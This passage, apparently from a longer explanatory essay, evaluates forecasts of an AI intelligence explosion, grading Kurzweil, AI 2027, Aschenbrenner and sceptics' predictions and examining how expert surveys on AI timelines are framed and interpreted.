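Other dangers depend on the pace. Over five years, legislators can pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one, and researchers can test safeguards on each system before a slightly stronger one arrives, but hardly any of this is possible in six months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects the economy to give some warning. According to Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that world output will double over a four-year period (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it ever doubles in a single year. An intelligence explosion confined to a few data centres might give no such warning.

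The pace of AI progress matters most for the balance of power. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its rivals. With steady progress, in which capability doubles every six months, its AI is twice as capable as theirs. At ten times that pace, six months allows ten doublings, so its AI is about a thousand times as capable, and its rivals and its own government might have no way to check what it did next. Steady progress could also end in disaster, but one company would be unlikely to gain such a large lead.

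## How past forecasts by believers and sceptics have turned out

Believers and sceptics have been making forecasts about AI for decades, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Both sides need scoring by the same rules, because people can easily excuse a miss on their own side as bad timing but treat one on the other side as bad judgement.

### What makes a forecast gradable

A forecast needs a date, a threshold and a probability to be graded fairly. Without a date, the forecaster can always ask for more time, and without a threshold, they can argue afterwards about whether an event counts. The probability matters because a single event proves little against a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance.

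Researchers often use the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. The average over many forecasts is far more informative than any one score.

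Many singularity forecasts name a year without saying whether it is the mode, the most likely year, or the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 9 per cent in 2029 and 7 per cent in 2030, and splits the other 44 per cent between later years and never. The mode is 2027 but the median is 2030, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 25 per cent. In forecasts like this, the mode is usually earlier than the median, because the event can't happen in the past but could happen a very long time from now.

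### Kurzweil's curves and dates

Ray Kurzweil calls his version of accelerating change the law of accelerating returns. He expects progress to be exponential, and in some fields faster than exponential. In a 2001 essay, he calculated that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

His best-known chart plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It shows how long ago each one happened and how long it was until the next, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which suggests that major changes have been arriving faster and faster for billions of years.

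Critics reply that the line on Kurzweil's chart depends on which events he chose. People know more about the recent past, so they tend to list more milestones from it. Suppose someone picks three events from between a billion and 100 million years ago, three from between 100 million and 10 million years ago, and so on down to the last few decades, spacing them evenly on the logarithmic scale. Each event is then about 2.15 times as old as the next, so the gap between them is always about 54 per cent of the older event's age. The events form a straight line on his chart, and the gaps shrink towards zero at whatever date the person makes the list, so a historian who did this in 1900 would have found history converging on 1900.

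Kurzweil answered by combining 15 lists from different sources, but this doesn't help if all the list-makers had the same bias. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled one of the lists, became one of his critics. The objection makes the chart poor evidence of acceleration, but acceleration may still have happened. Kremer's population figures at least measure a defined quantity, as does Kurzweil's chart of how much computing $1,000 buys, which spans several changes of technology.

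Kurzweil expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He puts the singularity in 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created in a year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005. The first forecast can be graded because in 2002 he bet $20,000 on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a human took the AI for the human 73 per cent of the time. That test was much easier than the bet's, but the result came four years before a deadline that many experts had thought absurdly early. The 2045 forecast has no usable threshold, because nobody knows how to measure whether one intelligence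 is a billion times more powerful than another.

Assessments of Kurzweil's wider record vary greatly. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from a book he had published in 1999, and found 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University, asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions. They rated fewer than half of those for 2009 as true or mostly true, and more than half of those for 2019 as simply false.

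Kurzweil judged his own forecasts leniently, but he was better at predicting what computers would be able to do than what people would do with them. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He also predicted, wrongly, that by 2009 people would produce most of their text by dictation and that the economy would grow continuously over the preceding decade.

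### How AI 2027 gets to superintelligence

The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented as their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI goes from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027.

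The first stage ends when OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of the company's best programmer, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when this would happen partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. They started from an AI that could do 15-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability in March 2025, and assumed the horizon would double every 4.5 months. Eli Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten years of work, a little over 16 doublings from 15 minutes.

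At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings take about six years and end in 2031. But Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before, in which case they take about three years and end in 2028. Even infinitely many such doublings would take only 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite around the end of 2028. Nobody could tell from the data which curve was right, but the choice between them changed the date by three years, even before allowing for AI speeding up research.

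The second stage covers the feedback step. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long human researchers would need to cross each gap between milestones without more computing power, then divides that time by an estimate of how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of software progress, compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
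|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | |

In the scenario, AI does about 118 years' worth of human research in nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for bottlenecks, guessing that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

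The forecasters gave very wide ranges. For the last gap, their 80 per cent interval ran from 2.4 years of human research to a million years. Even assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. The table clearly states what they believed about the feedback step, but it is not independent evidence for it.

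### A title that misled readers

The title gives the year the forecasters thought most likely, 2027, but most readers took it as the date by which the forecasters expected all this to happen. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to after 2050. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

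Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says they kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely, and "it would be annoying to change". The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning they thought there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

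In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the AI 2027 team had tried to make the most important developments the most likely ones, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Reading a detailed story this way is right, given the conjunction fallacy, but a catchy date on the cover discourages it. The team didn't add a note to the website explaining the difference between mode and median until November 2025.

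In a January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland complains that the Guardian, the Washington Post and other newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median. This made the forecasters seem to have retreated much further than they had. Lifland accepts part of the blame, since the forecasters had not reported their old medians prominently.

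### How the forecasters graded themselves

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario's forecast, and concluded that overall progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes predicted to take 13 months would take 20. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to about 75 per cent on the basis of more data.

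Individual results varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's fictional company led its rivals by three to nine months, while the real leaders were at most about two months apart.

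The result also depended on the graders' choices. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gave a pace of 75 per cent, but they preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power. For time horizons, they reported that the real trend was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The second score is fairer because readers could judge the forecast only by the published curve.

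Their lowest score was for uplift, the most relevant measure for the feedback step. The blog Second Thoughts reported that uplift was only 17 per cent of what the forecasters had predicted. In the comments, Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this misread the score, which was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Kokotajlo said uplift had then risen about as steeply as they expected, from a lower starting point. That distinction matters, but they had still overestimated how useful AI already was, as programmers had in METR's first trial.

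Outside checks were also fairly favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that by the end of September, events had caught up with the predictions for August 2025. But a month's delay is substantial in a four-month forecast, and short forecasts are the easiest to get right.

The scenario's account of mid-2026 did worse. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team's own review from August, puts the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's but lists several misses. China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, as far as anyone could tell, and the leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario. The team's largest numerical error was expecting far more people to name AI or technology in a survey about the country's problems.

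### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published an unusually full history of their forecasts. The table shows their median forecasts for when AI will match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
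| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

A new model caused part of the delay in the winter of 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027*. A large part of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The team had also found a bug in one of the old models that made its median about nine months too early.

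In the spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier again. They explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how the main forecasters had moved towards its more cautious position during 2025, then moved back. FutureSearch changed its own forecast from 2032 to 2031.

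The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, so its contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

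Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. They acknowledged the surprise and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. The new forecast still depends partly on the same model, now restricted to the runs that match METR's figure. Those runs give a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while the forecasters' simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

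This gives reason to doubt the new date. A model that has just failed badly may have other flaws, and METR gave a wide range for the estimate behind the figure of 1.7. If AI's real contribution was closer to the 1.3 implied by METR's figures for all developers, there is much less reason for the revision.

### Good practice, or a claim that cannot lose?

Forecasts should change with the evidence, and it is a good sign that recent ones have moved both earlier and later. A forecaster who already expects next year's forecast to be earlier should move it now. By that standard, the older record is less impressive. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in 2022, and Lifland's fell from 2060 to 2031 between 2021 and 2025, with both almost never moving later. Both forecasters seem to have responded too slowly to the evidence for years.

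Forecasters can also overreact. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that if a forecaster starts at probability p and updates rationally until the outcome is known, the squares of the changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Suppose someone gives an event a 25 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, lowers it to 10 per cent, then raises it to 50. The average total should be about 0.19, and the squares of these two changes already add up to about 0.18. The final change, from 50 per cent to 0 or 100, will add another 0.25, for a total of about 0.43. One such history could be bad luck, but a forecaster with many like it is reacting too strongly to news.

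*AI 2027* is close to unfalsifiable in a few places, because its forecasters could excuse almost any outcome. If 2027 passes uneventfully, the original forecasters can point to their medians. If progress is slow but in the right direction, they can say that events are moving at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. And since August 2026 their forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave the forecasts untested. This last condition is reasonable, but someone will have to judge how much of a slowdown is enough to excuse a miss.

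However, they have kept their old forecasts public, published the errors in their code and given probabilities for events they defined. If 2027 ends with no superhuman AI researcher and no serious slowdown, their November forecast will have been wrong about something they all called likely. Outsiders may still find it hard to check whether AI has reached the threshold. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on its AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI, and no company will ever make that choice in public.

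### Two earlier scenarios

Part of Kokotajlo's reputation comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted that models would reason in written steps, that companies would spend $100 million on a training run, and that governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips. Some of his dates were too late. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but an AI from Meta already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. Kokotajlo has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

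This record is impressive, but it should be given somewhat less weight than it first seems to deserve. People noticed the scenario largely because it proved accurate, and Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to most of its details. It also covers only the kind of progress already under way. He considers *AI 2027* more speculative because it continues past the start of an intelligence explosion.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, made bolder claims about the next few years. Two years later, its main predictions stood as follows.

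| Prediction | Position in mid-2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | About 83% on a benchmark of such work | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | Roughly right | On track |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | Faster than he expected | On track |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give the United States a lasting lead | Chinese open models three to six months behind | Wrong |
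| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Strong at coding, but no complete research project without people | Open |
| The US government starts its own project to build general AI by 2027 or 2028 | No such project | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | | Too early |

Two of these grades depend on how one reads the prediction. The first is generous, because a model can score highly on benchmarks without outpacing graduates at their jobs, and Hong found that even newer models did not meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The other is the grade on open models. Aschenbrenner's argument for guarding the secrets of the best models depends on those secrets giving a lasting lead, and a lead of three to six months is short. A defender could still say that he was right about open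 models in a narrow sense, because the very best models are still secret.

His clearest success was in predicting investment. The predictions that make the essay a singularity scenario have not yet reached their dates.

### Where the sceptics were wrong

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) to forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have been answered so far. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts in the relevant field gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores on this question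 were 0.95 and 0.84, both much worse than tossing a coin.

Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. But both groups expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the tournament does not show that people always underestimate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

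Sceptics have often been less precise than this. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title gives no date or threshold, so nobody can grade it strictly. If it is read in the ordinary way, as a claim that progress from deep learning would soon stall, it was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and systems based on deep learning have since solved famous mathematical problems. Marcus was right that such models would keep making things up and failing in unexpected ways. Some later systems also combine them with other software, such as proof checkers, which is close to what he recommended.

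The habit is an old one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed chess programs in 1965 and lost a game to one two years later.

Some people who took transformative AI seriously also expected it too late. In a 2020 forecast with a median around 2050, Ajeya Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. A review by Alexander, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, puts the real figure at about 200 per cent, or a tripling. Over five years, algorithms would become less than 4 times as efficient at the first rate and more than 240 times as efficient at the second. Cotra had based the estimate mainly on an older, easier image-recognition task for which researchers had already found most of the big savings.

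A few sceptics have made dated predictions that can soon be tested properly. *My AI Predictions for 2027* says that AI will not outperform most programmers or AI researchers by then, will not substantially speed up software development, and will not have taken many jobs outside a few fields. It puts the writer's own productivity gain from AI at under 25 per cent. The prediction about software development already looks doubtful, since Kwa's best guess for Anthropic was an uplift of 2.5, but the one about jobs still looks reasonable.

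### Where the sceptics were right

For most of AI's history, sceptics who predicted that general AI would not arrive on schedule were right. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000.

Driverless cars show the same pattern. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had published a list of dated predictions, which he promised to grade every year until 2050. He correctly predicted that driverless cars would spread much more slowly than their makers claimed.

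Sceptics deserve credit for this, but anyone who says "not yet" every year will be right until the year general AI is built. If we knew only that AI had been a field for 70 years without anyone building general AI, a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would put the chance of someone building it at 1 in 72 in the next year and about 12 per cent in the next ten years. That is a fair starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but a forecaster in 2026 can also consider what current AI systems can do.

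The best sceptical forecasts reject a particular date but not the whole idea. Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", meaning AI with roughly a Nobel prizewinner's ability in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6 per cent, and the chance of AI at least that capable within ten years at above 50 per cent. In October, METR found that Anthropic still depended on people for the most important parts of training its models. If the date passes without powerful AI, as now seems likely, a forecaster who expects AI to transform the world will have earned an almost perfect score for the 6 per cent forecast.

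### Why near-term accuracy settles so little

The best short-term forecasters show no sign of agreeing about the next 50 years. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task within 15 years. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, they predicted a score of 40 per cent, and the best model reached 40.7. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

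This makes sense if the two groups mostly disagree about what happens after AI passes the benchmarks. Suppose a believer in an intelligence explosion had given AI an 80 per cent chance of olympiad gold by 2025, and a sceptic who expects fast technical progress but slow social change had given 60 per cent. AI's success then multiplies the odds in favour of the believer's view by 80/60, or about 1.3, so someone who had put those odds at 1 to 4 should now put them at 1 to 3. If the sceptic had given 2.3 per cent, the factor would be about 35. A successful forecast about mathematics is therefore strong evidence against the view that AI could not do mathematics, but very weak evidence against views like Narayanan and Kapoor's.

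Nearly all the successful forecasts concern the automation step or the money companies spend on it. *AI 2027* is two forecasts in one, as a reader of Second Thoughts pointed out. It describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap. Doing well on the first part shows that the forecasters understand AI development, which is a reason to listen to them, but it does not test their guess that AI will make research 250 times as fast.

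Second Thoughts argued that the explosive view and more cautious ones make similar predictions until AI can do nearly everything people can. Lifland replied that there should be plenty of evidence before then, though it will need careful interpretation. The uplift scores suggest that both are partly right. Uplift was the scenario's worst result in February, but by November the forecasters thought AI's contribution was five months ahead of schedule. AI improved a great deal in those nine months, but the forecasters had also changed how they estimated its contribution. Forecasts about the feedback step will be hard to score until people measure uplift consistently from year to year.

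Forecasts about the transformation step have even less of a track record. Respondents to the 2025 survey were nearly right about what AI could do, but less accurate about its effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, about half the real figure of $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, roughly three times the actual share of about 0.6 per cent.

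Better tests will come in 2030, when more questions from the 2022 tournament can be settled. They include what share of US output will come from software and information services, what share of adults in rich countries will be working or looking for work, and whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that last outcome a 1 per cent chance, and the experts gave it 9 per cent.

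## What experts believe and how much their opinion counts

Nobody can yet check most forecasts about the feedback and transformation steps, so believers and sceptics both appeal to expert opinion. Experts take these scenarios more seriously than they did in 2009, but their answers still differ by decades, depending on who replies and exactly what they are asked.

### From the AAAI panel to surveys of thousands

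In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a group of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. They met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a coming singularity. The group suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so the panelists may not all have doubted the same thing.

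Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities, but they said that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which probably influenced the panel. About five years later, Selman noted in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had started to work. The panel's scepticism is therefore weak evidence about today's far more capable AI.

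*Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019) reviews early surveys of expert opinion. In 1973, most respondents to a survey by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, thought human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, which was a good forecast. About forty years later, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups, and the median answer was a 50 per cent chance of reaching that level by 2040.

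Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, has led the largest series of expert surveys. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), she and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 352 who replied in 2016 gave this a 50 per cent chance by about 2061. A similar survey in 2022 produced almost the same date, 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, which produced a much earlier date, 2047.

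Grace's team also asked about the feedback step, the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent. That was the middle of five options, so someone with no opinion might also choose it. The median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after it could do every task, and a 60 per cent chance after 30 years.

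So machine-learning researchers changed their minds about when automation would come, but hardly at all about what would follow it. This was reasonable, because most of the new evidence in those years was about what AI could do.

### How the question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, Grace's team asked some researchers about tasks and others about occupations. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every job. Yet the researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of beating people at all tasks by 2047 and at all occupations by 2116. Quoting only one of these dates could make the surveyed researchers look like believers or sceptics.

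Researchers can ask experts for the year by which human-level AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives by a given year. The choice can affect whether opinion seems to have moved. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 49 people who had answered a survey in 2016 answered again in 2019, and their combined date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. The overall change was not statistically significant. The change was significant among people who estimated the chance by a given year (p = 0.03), but there was no sign of one among those who named a year (p = 0.86).

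The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, executives, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. The institute asked when most of the panel would agree that there is a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

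The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but both dates assume that it happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Combining the two answers gives a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050, which does not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s. The experts also gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039 on the same assumption, or about 20 per cent overall, which is much too high to ignore.

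The same experts gave bolder answers when the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040. On average, they gave a 24 per cent chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11 per cent chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. That adds up to a 35 per cent chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, compared with only about 20 per cent that it would pass the professional test by then. The two figures can both be right, partly because one is a mean and the other a median, and partly because AI could change the world without mastering every office job.

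The institute had also asked the question about importance nine months earlier. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rating on a ten-point scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Following the same people helps because an average can also change when different people answer, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* notes.

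One of the panel's best-known results came from a confusing question. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't. That expert should answer 36 per cent (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

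At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23 per cent means. The institute corrected its report but defended asking about the panel's future opinion, on the grounds that it can check the answers later. A commenter also objected that even the "slow" option included household robots that could load a dishwasher by 2030, which left no option for people who expected less.

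Even good forecasting questions go out of date quickly. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a set of hard programming problems, and the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33 per cent of them by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Although a commenter noted that this meant solving only five of the 15 problems, two more than earlier models had solved between them, the median expert had expected it to take five years.

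### Twenty-five researchers in their own words

Surveys seldom show why people disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion requires that it eventually sustain itself without people.

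Twenty of the 25 people named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have held both views. These views are compatible, because people can take precautions against something they doubt will happen. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

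The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected it to require conceptual breakthroughs. One former company researcher explained the gap by saying that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen arguments against fast progress turn out to be false. Other participants said that strong believers leave universities to join the companies, and that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics have incentives too, and one said that an academic who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

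The interviews can't show which explanation matters most. Researchers could find out by questioning people before and after they change jobs. If new employees already held their views at university, selection explains much of the gap. If they change their minds after joining, inside information or company culture is a more likely explanation. The four former company researchers had mixed views, but four people are too few to settle the question, and some may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues.

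Field and colleagues say they are not claiming a consensus, and their sample could not support one. They invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and others through contacts in an AI safety training programme, but 157 didn't take part. The share of those invited who held the majority's concern could be anywhere from 11 per cent, if none of the 157 shared it, to 97 per cent, if all of them did.

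Müller and Bostrom had faced this problem when they wrote to the 100 most-cited researchers in AI, of whom only 29 replied. In their invitation, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody replied, and they especially urged people who thought the exercise misguided to respond.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

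For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

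*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes some differences in method. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and between 12 and 21 per cent did on each question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Including them would lower the 39 per cent figure to between 31 and 34 per cent. When they repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the published figure rose to 44 per cent.

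Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into the economic model that Korinek and colleagues had built. The median result was US growth in 2030 of 5.4 per cent from the public's answers and 17.1 per cent from the staff's, which is higher than in the model's extreme scenario. The respondents did not forecast these growth rates themselves, and some might have rejected them.

Anthropic's staff know more than the public about how fast AI is improving. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff and 26 per cent of American adults said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. But many of the staff write software, which AI does unusually well, so they may expect too much progress in other jobs. Programmers in METR's first trial also badly misjudged how much AI was helping them. Many employees would presumably become richer if the company's technology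 transformed the economy, which doesn't make their forecast wrong but is a good reason to ask for evidence beyond their word.

The staff's optimism and the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 conflict less than they seem to, because an AI could make a great discovery and still be worse than a good professional at many ordinary jobs. All these surveys came before METR's October assessment of Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so some respondents might now answer differently.

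### What a count of opinions can support

A large sample can contain much less information than it seems to, because colleagues read the same papers and discuss them over lunch. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of c, then the average of n people is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent people. With a correlation of just 0.1, Anthropic's 1,334 employees count as about ten people, and no number of extra colleagues could raise the figure above ten.

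It is also unclear who counts as an expert. Machine-learning researchers understand the automation step best, but the transformation step is mostly about economics and institutions. Most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). That skill may not extend to forecasting technology decades ahead, and superforecasters have underestimated AI before. Nobody has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions, so we have no good way to decide whose answers deserve more weight.

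Expert opinion still makes it hard to call an intelligence explosion either ridiculous or certain, because many researchers who build AI give it a substantial chance and many others doubt it. But if half of them say 5 per cent and half say 95, the average of 50 per cent mostly shows that one group is badly wrong, not that the true chance is 50 per cent.

It would be more useful to ask experts what would change their minds. METR (2025) tried something similar in a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change in several hypothetical situations. Answers like these show which future measurements would reduce disagreement.

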